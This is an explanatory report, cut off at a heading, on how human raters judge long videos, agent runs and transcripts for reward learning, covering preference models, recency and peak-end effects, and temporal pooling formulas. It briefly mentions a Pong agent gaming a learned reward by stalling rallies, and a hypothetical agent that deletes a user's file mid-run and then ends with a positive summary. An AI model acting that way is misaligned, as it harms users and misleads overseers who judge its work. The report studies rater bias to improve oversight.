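# Collecting human judgments of long videos, agent runs and transcripts for reward learning

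## What is asked of a person who judges a long output, and what does reward learning do with the answer?

Reward learning trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher score, so somebody first has to write a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. In many video games, the points on the screen can serve as the reward. Nobody quite knows how to write the rule for tidying a table or scrambling an egg, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. In reward learning, people say which samples of the system's behaviour are better, a program fits a reward function to their answers, and the system trains on that function.

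This report uses "rater" for anyone who judges an output, though different fields say annotator, assessor, observer or subject. A rater who watches a one-minute video, or reads the record of an AI agent's hundred-step software repair, gives one answer about many moments, some good and some bad. Television engineers have studied since the 1990s how people reduce a long, uneven sequence to one verdict. Their viewers judged picture quality, which is much simpler to judge than an agent's conduct, so some of their findings may not carry over.

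### From two clips to a reward function

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure that much later work has followed. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games, and they hid the true score from the learning system. The procedure runs as a loop:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores its trajectory: the full record of what it observed and did.
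2. The program cuts short segments out of the stored trajectories and shows the rater two of them as film clips. It keeps several reward functions, fitted to different samples of the answers, and prefers pairs on which these disagree most.
3. The rater picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program throws "can't tell" away.
4. The program adjusts the reward functions so that they predict the collected answers better.
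5. The agent trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour to judge.

People need to keep comparing the agent's behavior as it trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. When they collected comparisons throughout training, agents trained on 700 of them did nearly as well on the robot tasks as agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, given in under an hour.

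Step 4 needs a bridge between a reward function, which scores single steps, and a rater's choice between whole clips. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works like the Elo ratings of chess players: the gap between two scores gives the probability that one side wins. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward of step $t$, where the agent observed $o_t$ and did $a_t$. The score of a segment $\sigma$ is the sum over its steps, known as the partial return:

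$$R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

The predicted probability that the rater prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

If the two sums are 3 and 2, the formula gives the first segment a 73% chance of winning. Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ to make the loss small, where the loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave that answer. In the example, a vote for the first segment has a loss of 0.31 and a vote for the second has a loss of 1.31, so a surprising vote changes the reward function more than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in score.

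### The assumption inside the sum

Every step enters $R(\sigma)$ with the same weight. Suppose two clips contain the same step rewards in a different order, with a robot stumbling early in one and late in the other. The sums are equal, so the formula predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either clip. Christiano and colleagues noted in a footnote that leaving out a discount for time could be read as treating the rater as indifferent to when things happen. Duration, however, does affect the sum. If a bad stretch lasts twice as long at the same reward per step, it lowers the sum by twice as much.

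Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, noted that if a rater's judgment is modelled as a sum of step rewards, the rater would have to assess each step independently and then perform "an accurate unweighted sum" over the whole run. They used the sum themselves, but acknowledged that its appeal is simplicity and mathematical convenience and that the psychological evidence for it is thin. A rater gives one answer for a whole segment while the agent needs a reward at every step, and a sum lets the program spread that answer across the steps. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms also maximise sums of rewards, so they can use the fitted function unchanged.

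Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, doubted the assumption for two reasons. Raters see a clip in order, so early events can affect how they judge later ones, and earlier psychology research suggests that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. The sum is still the usual choice. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calls it the dominant preference model, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) give the same formula in their review, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, and *SP3O* (2026) says most existing work still uses it. Researchers have also proposed alternatives that weight the steps or compare each decision with the best one available.

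In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors written instructions that partly settled how to combine the moments of a clip into one judgment. The contractors were to judge only events they saw in the clip and, in the Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For a robot arm reaching towards a dot, they were to treat being near for a while and far for a while as worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A sum of step rewards can reproduce this rule if the reward falls faster and faster with distance. A rater who compares two long videos or agent runs without such a rule has to improvise one.

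### Clips of a second and a half

The clips used in 2017 were also very short. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds and the Atari clips 1.7, and contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths by weighing information against rating time. Single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent a while working out what was happening, but beyond a certain length, their time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The team tried to pick the shortest length at which this was true.

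Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues cut trajectories into short clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. But short clips give judges less context. Christiano and colleagues' agent never cleared the first level of the game Qbert on human feedback, and they suspected that short clips of that game were confusing to judge.

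A clip of a second and a half barely tests the equal-weight sum, because the rater has little to forget and the quality has little time to change. By 2026, raters were judging longer outputs. The 59 professionals in *MovieRoll* (2026) compared generated videos of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) averaged about 30 steps on two software benchmarks and reached as many as 200. Raters spent 20 to 30 minutes on a single agent run or transcript in *Counsel* (2026) and 10 to 40 minutes in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026). At the 2017 pace, a rater would have made 240 to 400 comparisons in 20 minutes.

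### Why television engineers went from short clips to long ones

Television laboratories had gone through a similar change in the 1990s. Their standard tests used clips of about 10 seconds. Then broadcasters moved to digital compression, which saves capacity by discarding detail, and how much damage this does depends on what is in the picture. *Subjective quality evaluation* (Alpert and Evain, 1997) described the resulting faults as neither regular nor consistent. A codec (the program that compresses and restores the picture) might reproduce a newsreader perfectly and a football crowd very badly a minute later, so a 10-second clip could show only its best or its worst performance.

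Most laboratories take their methods from ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), a standard that the International Telecommunication Union has revised since 1974. According to the standard, ten seconds is too short for a representative judgment of the quality a viewer would meet in a real service, and experimenters found it very hard to choose representative clips. The European consortium behind Alpert and Evain's article responded with single stimulus continuous quality evaluation, or SSCQE. Viewers watch programme segments of at least five minutes once, with no perfect copy for comparison, and move a slider as the quality rises and falls. A computer records the slider's position twice a second.

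Internet streaming gave engineers another reason to study long sequences. Streaming players switch between versions of a film at different bit rates as the connection speed changes, so the quality varies even when the scene doesn't. For *Modeling the Time-varying Subjective Quality of HTTP Video Streams with Rate Adaptations* (2013), researchers at the University of Texas at Austin made videos with these changes in quality and recorded the position of each viewer's slider at every frame, 30 times a second.

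### Ratings, averages and agreement

A slider reading is an instantaneous rating, given while the sequence runs. For example, a viewer holds the slider at 80 out of 100 while the picture is sharp and drops it to 30 when the picture breaks into blocks. A retrospective rating is one overall verdict given after the end, such as 60 for the whole film. *Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming* (2018) collected both kinds for the same streamed videos, so its data can be used to check how the instantaneous ratings relate to the overall one. A preference comparison in reward learning is, in effect, a retrospective judgment of two sequences at once. The program has no record of the rater's moment-by-moment impressions, so it has to infer the reward for each step from the final choices.

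A mean opinion score, or MOS, is the average of several raters' scores for one item. On the common five-grade scale, from 1 for "bad" to 5 for "excellent", four raters who give a clip 5, 4, 4 and 3 produce a MOS of 4. ITU recommends at least 15 raters in most tests and asks laboratories to publish a 95% confidence interval with each mean. The interval extends on either side of the mean by 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters, which is about half a grade for 15 raters whose scores have a standard deviation of one grade. Averaging across raters does not correct an error they all make, so if each of them neglected the first half of a film, the MOS would not reflect that half, however many raters the laboratory hired.

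Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general form

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. The correction can be drastic. For *Inter-Agent Influence*, pairs of people checked the same findings of an automatic scorer and agreed 76% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.14. Working backwards, chance agreement must have been about 72%, which is what one would expect if each rater had simply said "correct" to five findings out of six. On another part of the same task the pairs agreed less often, 68% of the time, and kappa was higher, at 0.27. A raw percentage therefore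 says little until one knows how lopsided the answers were.

### Memory, protocol and tiredness

A rating of a long sequence can be wrong because the rater remembers the sequence poorly, because the protocol (the instrument and the instructions) is flawed, or because the rater is tired. It is hard to tell the cause from a single bad rating, but experimenters can identify it by changing one factor at a time.

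The order of events in a long output can affect how a rater remembers and scores it, even when the rater is fresh and the protocol is fixed. If moving a fault from the beginning of a film to its end changes the retrospective rating, the rater has not weighted the moments equally. The consortium that developed SSCQE ran experiments of this kind, and ITU warns that noticeable faults in roughly the last 10 to 15 seconds can distort the overall score (the recency effect). Most raters make these errors in the same direction, so the reward-learning formula's 10% allowance for random answers does not remove them, and the fitted reward function is likely to include them as if they were preferences.

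Protocol effects appear when the video stays the same but the way of asking for judgments changes. When people rate a video continuously with a slider, for example, they take time to react. In the pilot study for *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* (2020), this lag varied from person to person and with the stiffness of the slider. A dip in the rating curve therefore arrives late, and the length of the delay is unrelated to picture quality. Participants who had used the slider throughout a video also often found it hard to give an overall score afterwards. The pilot was small and this finding rests on participants' own impressions, but if they were right, a protocol meant to get around the limits of memory can also put extra load on it.

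Raters tire over a session, so they can misjudge even a very short clip if it comes late enough in the day. Showing the same item early and late tests for this. ITU advises sessions of no more than half an hour and an order of presentation that balances out tiredness from one session to the next. Short clips did not protect the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 study from tiredness, because they compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task, over 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. The study's formula treats the chance of a random answer as constant. If raters make more mistakes as the hours pass, the formula gives late answers too much weight and early ones too little.

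## Which moments decide an overall rating?

Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement of scene-dependent quality variations in digitally coded television pictures*, showed people sequences of 10 and 30 seconds in MPEG-2, an early format for digital television, at bit rates from 1 to 7.5 megabits per second. Viewers typically rated a 30-second sequence about half a point lower on a five-point scale when the same faults fell in the last 10 seconds instead of the first 10. A reward function that adds up all moments with equal weight would predict no difference.

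Half a point is an eighth of the whole scale and about as large as the margin of error in the earlier example with 15 raters. The situation also comes up in ordinary broadcasts. *Recency effect in the subjective assessment of digitally-coded television pictures* (1995), a conference paper by the same researchers, explains that an encoder working at a constant bit rate runs out of capacity when a scene has a lot of motion. If their result holds generally, a programme with a car chase at the end will score worse than one with the same chase and the same picture damage at the start.

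*Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) reports five experiments on the position, length and severity of faults. Viewers gave a 30-second sequence a poorer rating when its worst stretch came at the end than at the beginning. But the difference disappeared when viewers judged the picture continuously as they watched.

Aldridge and colleagues thought the recency effect probably arose because working memory, which holds what a person currently has in mind, is short-term. The result with continuous rating fits this explanation, since a viewer who judges the opening seconds as they pass has already formed an opinion of them by the end. Hands and Avons interpreted their results using the belief-adjustment model of the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn, in which a person holds a running opinion and revises it with each new piece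 of evidence.

Gradual changes in quality have a similar effect. In *Measuring points for video subjective assessment*, Dutta, Gizlice and colleagues (2026) found that videos whose quality rose over time earned higher mean opinion scores than videos whose quality fell. They call the moments or events that most influence a rating "measuring points". Memory of earlier viewings also affected ratings, as people rated a video higher the first time they saw it than when it was repeated. The streaming experiment in *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* also suggests that viewers like improvement. Ratings did not fall steadily as the swings in quality grew, and the videos with the largest swings had about 25% more upward switches than the others.

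### How bad the fault was and how long it lasted

In a regression analysis, Hands and Avons found that the best predictor of a rating was the fault's peak intensity, meaning how bad the picture got at its worst. The fault's length had little effect.

*Continuous quality assessment of digitally-coded television pictures* (Aldridge, Hands and colleagues, 1998) found much the same in 24-minute sequences. Viewers used the SSCQE slider throughout and gave an overall judgment at the end. The deepest dips in the slider record influenced that judgment disproportionately, even though continuous rating had removed the recency effect from 30-second sequences. The length of the dips had relatively little influence.

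Stalls are a fault specific to streaming, in which the player runs out of data and the picture freezes. In *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming*, ratings fell as stalls got longer, but the decline began to slow at 2 seconds. It sped up again at 6 seconds, which the researchers suggested was when viewers lost patience. *Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming* reports the slowing later, at stalls of more than 4 seconds. Viewers therefore neglect duration only to a degree, and may stop neglecting it once a fault has lasted long enough to be annoying in itself.

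How much viewers penalised a stall also depended on the video and the screen. They penalised stalls more in videos with a lot of motion and a coherent story, even when the stalls came at the same moment and lasted about as long. They also penalised stalls about 10% more on a phone than on a high-definition monitor, and 18% more than on a large ultra-high-definition television. A model that gives each type of fault a fixed penalty would miss both differences.

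Viewers gradually forgive a fault after it has passed. Hands (2001), in *Temporal characterisation of forgiveness effect*, measured how ratings changed over time after severe and mild faults in sound and picture. Forgiveness was greater at first for severe faults but continued longer after mild ones. This may partly explain why a fault's position affects the overall rating. In a half-minute film, viewers can forgive a fault in the opening seconds while they watch the clean picture that follows, but they have no time to forgive one in the last seconds.

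In *Subjective responses to constant and variable quality video*, Hands and Cheng kept average quality equal and varied only how much it fluctuated. Viewers preferred constant quality to quality that moved between low and high, but rated it no differently from quality that moved between medium and high. A plain average predicts no preference in either case. A rule that gives extra weight to the worst moment predicts the first result, but it also predicts at least a small penalty for the milder fluctuations, which Hands and Cheng did not find. Perhaps viewers give a dip extra weight only if they notice it.

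### Memory as a film or as a set of snapshots

Psychologists had found a similar neglect of duration in people's judgments of pleasure and pain. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) compared two ideas of how people remember an episode. In the first, memory works like a film that people can replay, adding up the moments, so a longer bad episode seems worse. In the second, memory keeps only a few snapshots and no direct record of time, so people can only average the snapshots. The film idea corresponds to the partial return in reward learning. Fredrickson and Kahneman favoured a version of the snapshot idea in which most moments get a weight of zero and a few get large weights.

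The first experiment used six pleasant and six unpleasant film clips without a plot, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a medical film of an amputation. Each of 32 students saw half of the clips in full, which lasted roughly one to two minutes each, and about the first third of each of the others. While watching, they moved a knob that lit up a row of 15 coloured lights to show how good or bad they felt. After each clip, they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

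The full versions of the pleasant clips were three times as long as the short ones, but the average overall rating rose only from 50 to 53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the unpleasant clips, discomfort rose from 55 to 65. The students felt steadily worse as the unpleasant clips went on, and this accounted for the whole effect. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the most extreme moment and the last 10 seconds, the correlation between length and overall rating was −0.02 for unpleasant clips and 0.06 for pleasant ones. The most extreme moment on its own correlated at about 0.76 with the overall rating in both groups. The students did notice the difference in length, estimating that the long versions were twice as long as the short ones.

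Some of these results are hard to interpret because the rating scale ends at 100. If people rated a clip by adding up its moments, three times as much discomfort should give a rating about three times as high, but a rating of 55 cannot triple on this scale. One of the pleasant clips gives clearer evidence against adding. Students who saw the full film of waves breaking on a beach reported positive feelings on average throughout, so adding would predict a higher rating for the full film than for its first third. Instead, they rated it 45, while students who saw only the first third rated it 51. However, only 16 students saw each version, and the longer version got the higher rating for four of the six pleasant clips.

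Fredrickson and Kahneman had also picked clips during which people's feelings changed little, so the peak, the end and the average of each clip were all similar. They calculated the average feeling during each clip and found that it added no information. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people do not simply add up moments, but weak evidence on whether they use the peak and the end or an ordinary average.

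In the second experiment, 96 students watched the same clips without the knob and ranked them at the end of the session. Half knew from the start that they would rank the clips. For unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and rank was 0.24 among those who knew and 0.12 among the rest, though the difference was only marginally significant. The students who knew are more like people who compare outputs for reward learning, who also know their task in advance.

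Ranking from memory changed the order of the pleasant clips, moving the clip of a puppy playing with a flower up and the clip of waves down. Fredrickson and Kahneman speculated that the students who hadn't expected to rank the clips were judging the idea of each clip rather than how they had felt while watching it. If that's right, a rater who waits too long before scoring a long video may score its premise.

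### Adding and averaging

Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, in which people read another person's discomfort ratings, given every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. The readers judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though it adds five more minutes of discomfort to the same 15 minutes. The longer series has a higher total but a lower average. Across all the series, the peak and the last number together accounted for 94% of the variance in the readers' judgments, and duration accounted for only another 3%.

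*Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) sets out the arithmetic. The short series sums to 15 and the long one to 19, so somebody who adds should find the long one worse. The peak and end average 8 in the short series and 6 in the long one, so somebody who follows the peak-end rule should find the long one better. But the plain averages, 5 and 4.75, also favour the long series. The example therefore counts against adding but doesn't distinguish the peak-end rule from ordinary averaging.

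Liersch and McKenzie also noted that memory could not explain this result, since the readers had all the numbers in front of them. They suspected the format, because people tend to average a list of numbers, while a bar chart makes it easier to judge the total shaded area, which amounts to adding. In the first of their three experiments, 113 students judged 36 series of discomfort ratings, some as lists and some as bar charts. The charts could make duration neglect disappear without drawing more attention to duration. A rater with a transcript can also see the whole record, so how an interface lays out the steps of an agent's run may affect whether the rater adds or averages them. These experiments did not test transcripts, though, and a page of text is much harder to take in than ten bars.

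People also neglect duration when they choose between two experiences of their own. In a cold-water experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, participants held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. Most preferred to repeat the longer trial. This is the closest experiment here to a preference comparison in reward learning, because people chose between two sequences, one of which contained the other.

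In a study of 101 colonoscopy patients, the procedures lasted 4 to 69 minutes. The worst moment and the last few minutes predicted well how bad the patients later said the procedure had been, but its length was not a significant predictor. Liersch and McKenzie mention that this evidence has been disputed because most of the patients were affected by anaesthesia. That objection doesn't apply to the attending physicians and nurses, whose overall evaluations were also unrelated to the procedure's length. They were also more like raters, since they were judging something that happened to somebody else.

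### Is it the peak and the end, or just the average?

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. The correlation between the peak-end score and the overall evaluation was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in overall evaluations. It predicted them better than the first part of an experience, its least intense part, its trend or its variability. Duration had essentially no effect. The average of all the moments predicted overall evaluations about as well as the peak-end score did.

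It is hard to tell whether the peak and end or the average decides an overall rating, because they usually go together. An experience with a very bad moment tends to be bad on average as well. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which the peak correlated at about 0.8 with the average, and the end at 0.6 to 0.7. Studies that leave out the average can therefore attribute effects of the rest of the experience to the peak and end.

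Scharbert and colleagues asked 1,889 people several times a day for four weeks how they felt, and afterwards asked for an overall judgment of their well-being. Peaks and ends influenced that judgment even after accounting for the average. The size of the influence depended on the wording of the question, and the best or worst week and the final week had more influence than single moments did. In a long agent run, a bad phase might therefore influence a rating more than a single bad step, but judging a month of one's own life is very different from judging a software repair.

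*Analyzing Moment-to-Moment Data Using a Bayesian Functional Linear Model* estimated how much each part of a pilot episode for the American television network CBS contributed to viewers' overall rating. The last fifth carried about half of the total weight, four times as much as each earlier fifth. Peaks and troughs had no substantial effect. The ending is therefore the best predictor of how viewers rate a television story, whereas the worst moment is the best predictor when they rate television faults. This may be because a broken picture stands out against an otherwise clean one, while viewers expect a story to have low points.

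Neither result necessarily applies to an output that is good in some ways and bad in others. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) criticised research on the peak-end rule for relying mostly on simple, one-dimensional experiences, such as pain in a clinic. If a generated video has beautiful images but an impossible plot, it isn't obvious which moment is the peak.

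### When the ending does not dominate

The end of an experience matters more when people believe it is the end. In a study from Fredrickson's doctoral work, people talked with a new acquaintance in three 30-minute sessions, then gave their overall impression of the relationship. Some believed the interaction was over, while others expected it to continue on another day. The overall impressions of those who thought it was over closely matched how they had felt during the final conversation. There was no such match among those who expected to meet again, even though the final conversation was just as recent for them.

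The CBS data show a similar pattern. The last fifth mattered more for procedural dramas, which usually close a case within the episode, than for serial dramas, whose story carries on. Viewers of a serial may treat the end of an episode as a point in the middle of the story. Similarly, raters who see a segment of a longer agent run may give the last step less weight if they know the run continued, and more if the segment looks complete. This is a guess from two studies of other material, but it would be easy to test.

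People also seem to differ in how much weight they give to the beginning and the end. *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* compared two sets of videos, each about 31 seconds long, one with a poor first segment and the other with a poor last segment. Both sets had about the same average score on VMAF, an automatic measure of picture quality. 60% of the participants penalised the poor ending more (a recency effect). Others penalised the poor beginning more (a primacy effect), and some were neutral.

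The experiment had 92 valid participants, so 60% is about 55 people. Even if position made no difference to anyone, up to half of them would appear to give the end more weight by chance. So the 60% is only modest evidence that most people give the end more weight, and some of the apparent differences between people may be noise.

Inattention can also look like a primacy effect. In the pilot for the same study, participants gradually lost interest and attended only to the first few segments of each video. In the main experiment, the researchers asked participants to press a key at every stall and excluded those who did it too poorly. Paid raters who judge long outputs without such a check might well overweight the beginning.

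Even attentive people sometimes favour the beginning. *First impressions or good endings?* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) reports nine studies with 569 participants, who opened boxes at an imaginary garage sale and saw a sequence of objects with different values. All the boxes had the same total value. When asked soon afterwards, participants strongly preferred the boxes in which the valuable objects came first, and they overestimated what those boxes were worth. Participants first asked after a night's delay liked boxes with a cluster of valuable objects equally well wherever the cluster came, but those who had already given a judgment on the first day still preferred early rewards.

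This is the opposite of what happened with television faults. The garage-sale participants were learning about rewards, not watching for damage, and either difference could explain the result. Raters of AI outputs do some of both, so we don't know which direction their bias takes. The timing of their first opinion also matters, because a hasty early judgment may stick.

Continuous rating may not always remove the recency effect. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* notes that Fredrickson and Kahneman got similar overall evaluations from people who rated their feelings moment by moment and from people who did not. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's first experiment, where everyone rated continuously, the end of a pleasant clip still influenced the overall rating after they controlled for the peak. The end of an unpleasant clip had no separate influence, but the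 peak and the end were highly correlated (0.91) for those clips. Hands and Avons tested the effect of position more clearly because their sequences had a distinctly worse part.

### From half a minute to half an hour

The experiments that compared the same fault early and late used sequences of about 30 seconds. Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, collected overall ratings for sequences of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds, and their model gives a moment exponentially less weight the further it is from the end. Aldridge, Hands and colleagues used 24-minute sequences, and their finding about the depth and length of dips in quality suggests that the worst moments influence ratings and that raters neglect duration over that length. It doesn't support any particular size of recency effect.

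For long outputs, it matters whether the recency effect covers a fixed amount of time or a fixed share of the sequence. Ten seconds is a third of a 30-second film but less than 1% of a 24-minute one. If a moment's weight fades within a fixed number of seconds, the early parts of a film count less the longer it runs, and the first 20 minutes of a 24-minute film would hardly affect the rating. If the effect covers a fixed share, its distortion stays about the same at any length. The CBS result favours something closer to a fixed share, because the first four fifths of an episode still had half of the weight. But the result comes from a single kind of material, and a division into fifths cannot show whether the extra weight belongs to several minutes or to the final scene.

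How people form an opinion of a service over days or months is still not well understood. *Multi-episodic Perceived Quality of an Audio-on-Demand Service* (2020) describes traditional research on perceived quality as covering single interactions of several seconds to several minutes. Studies of repeated use have also found a recency effect and duration neglect. Fredrickson and Kahneman urged caution about extending their own results from minutes to months.

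Agent runs of 20 or 30 minutes fall within the range of lengths that researchers have studied, but in most of these experiments people judged picture quality or feelings. A viewer can't tell from a sharp picture at the end whether the picture was sharp earlier, whereas the last step of an agent's run can show whether the earlier steps worked. If a repaired program passes its tests at step 100, that is evidence about the change at step 40, and a rater is right to give it a lot of weight. But giving the ending that much weight would mislead a rater if the agent had deleted a user's file at step 40 and then finished with 60 competent steps and a positive summary.

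## By what rule do moments combine into one rating?

Software that grades video scores every frame, then uses an explicit formula to combine thousands of frame scores into one number. Engineers call any such formula temporal pooling, and the simplest is the plain average. For sequences of equal length, the average gives the same ranking as the partial return in reward learning, which is an equal-weight sum. Experiments in which the average fails to match human ratings are therefore also evidence against the equal-weight sum as a description of raters.

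### Four formulas

Write $d_t$ for the impairment at moment $t$, meaning how far the quality falls below perfect, and $D$ for the overall impairment a rater reports after $N$ moments. The plain mean is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} d_t$$

Percentile pooling ignores everything except the worst moments. If $W$ is the worst $k$% of moments and $|W|$ is how many there are, then

$$D = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W} d_t$$

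Tu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Temporal Pooling Methods for Blind Video Quality Assessment*, compared twelve pooling methods and set $k$ to 10 for this one. The peak-end rule keeps only the worst moment and the last:

$$D = \frac{\max_t d_t + d_N}{2}$$

Hamberg and de Ridder wanted a rule that would predict overall ratings from slider readings. They fitted it to both kinds of rating for a single 3-minute video. The model has two ingredients: exponential recency weights and a nonlinear average that gives strong impairments extra influence. The best fit had a time constant of 26 seconds and a power of 3. Written as a weighted power mean for a sequence of $T$ seconds, the two ingredients give

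$$D = \left(\frac{\sum_t w_t\, d_t^{\,3}}{\sum_t w_t}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad w_t = e^{-(T-t)/26}$$

A moment 18 seconds before the end has half the weight of the last moment, and one 36 seconds before the end has a quarter. The power of 3 makes severity matter much more than duration. With equal weights, doubling the severity of a single fault would double $D$, but doubling its length would raise $D$ by only 26%. This is close to the duration neglect that Hands and Avons found.

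### One fault, early or late

Suppose a 60-second video is flawless except for a single 10-second fault of size 1. The exponential weights give the last 10 seconds a share of

$$\frac{1-e^{-10/26}}{1-e^{-60/26}} = \frac{0.319}{0.901} \approx 0.35$$

and the first 10 seconds a share of about 0.05. Cubing a fault of size 1 leaves it unchanged, so the weighted average is simply that share, and $D$ is its cube root: 0.71 for the late fault and 0.37 for the early one. The other rules give very different answers.

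| Rule | Fault in the first 10 s | Fault in the last 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Worst 10% of moments | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peak-end average | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Exponential weights only | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Power of 3 only | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Exponential weights and power of 3 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

With exponential weights alone, the late fault counts almost seven times as much as the early one. Taking the cube root reduces this to about twice as much. The combined rule also counts even the early fault much more heavily than a plain mean would, because one bad stretch lowers the rating more than its length would suggest.

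The 1995 experiment by Aldridge and colleagues provides a rough check on the formula. In a 30-second sequence, the formula gives 0.60 for a fault in the first 10 seconds and 0.78 for the same fault in the last 10. Viewers' ratings differed by about half a grade between these positions. To produce that difference, the fault would have to be nearly three grades deep on a scale that spans only four. That is possible at the lowest bit rates in the experiment, but for milder faults the formula probably understates the recency effect.

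### Quick to fall, slow to recover

Viewers' moment-by-moment ratings depend on what they saw just before, though the formulas so far treat the quality of each moment as given. Seshadrinathan and Bovik (2011), in *Temporal Hysteresis Model of Time Varying Subjective Video Quality*, made 150 distorted versions of ten videos, each 8 to 10 seconds long. Viewers moved a slider as they watched and then scored the whole clip. Their ratings dropped sharply when the picture got worse but recovered slowly when it improved. The paper calls this hysteresis, a term from physics for a response that depends on past as well as present conditions.

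Their model adjusts the scores that software gives to each frame. Let $q_t$ be the software's quality score at moment $t$, with higher numbers meaning a better picture. In the notation of Tu and colleagues, the adjusted score $q'_t$ and the overall score $Q$ are

$$l_t = \min(q_{t-\tau}, \dots, q_{t-1}), \qquad q'_t = \alpha\, m_t + (1-\alpha)\, l_t, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t q'_t$$

Here $l_t$ is the memory term, the worst score in the previous $\tau$ seconds, and $m_t$ is a weighted average of the scores over the next $\tau$ seconds, with the most weight on the worst scores. Seshadrinathan and Bovik got good results with $\tau = 2$ seconds and $\alpha = 0.8$. If quality drops from 80 to 30 for one second and then returns to 80, the memory term stays at 30 for two more seconds, so the adjusted score is 70 during that time.

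Since the last step is a plain mean, a fault's position barely affects the overall rating. In the 60-second example, the overall impairment is about 0.17 for the early fault and 0.19 for the late one. The model therefore explains why viewers give lower ratings to the seconds after a fault, but it can't explain a recency effect of half a grade.

Listeners to telephone speech also react faster to drops in quality than to improvements, though much more slowly overall. *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* (2001) reports a time constant of about 10 seconds for large sudden drops and about 30 seconds for improvements. A second experiment found a recency effect in listeners' overall judgments.

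Slow reactions could produce a recency effect even if the listener forgets nothing. Suppose a listener's opinion moves towards the current quality with these time constants, closing about 63% of the gap in each, and the final rating is their opinion when the call ends. In a 60-second call, a 10-second fault of size 1 then lowers the rating by 0.63 if it comes last and by 0.12 if it comes first. If the listener recovered as fast as they reacted to the drop, the early fault would barely lower the rating.

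The 2 seconds for video and the 30 seconds for speech do not necessarily conflict, because a 10-second clip is too short to show a 30-second recovery. Speech also contains pauses, and listeners may need several sentences to be sure that a line has improved. *Modeling the Time-varying Subjective Quality of HTTP Video Streams with Rate Adaptations* also lists hysteresis among the difficulties in predicting slider ratings, and its model for 5-minute streams relies mainly on the last 15 seconds. More recent software learns some of this behaviour from data. The neural network in *Unified Quality Assessment of In-the-Wild Videos with Mixed Datasets Training* (Li, Jiang and Jiang, 2020) ends with a pooling layer modelled on viewers' memory.

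### Revising an opinion one piece at a time

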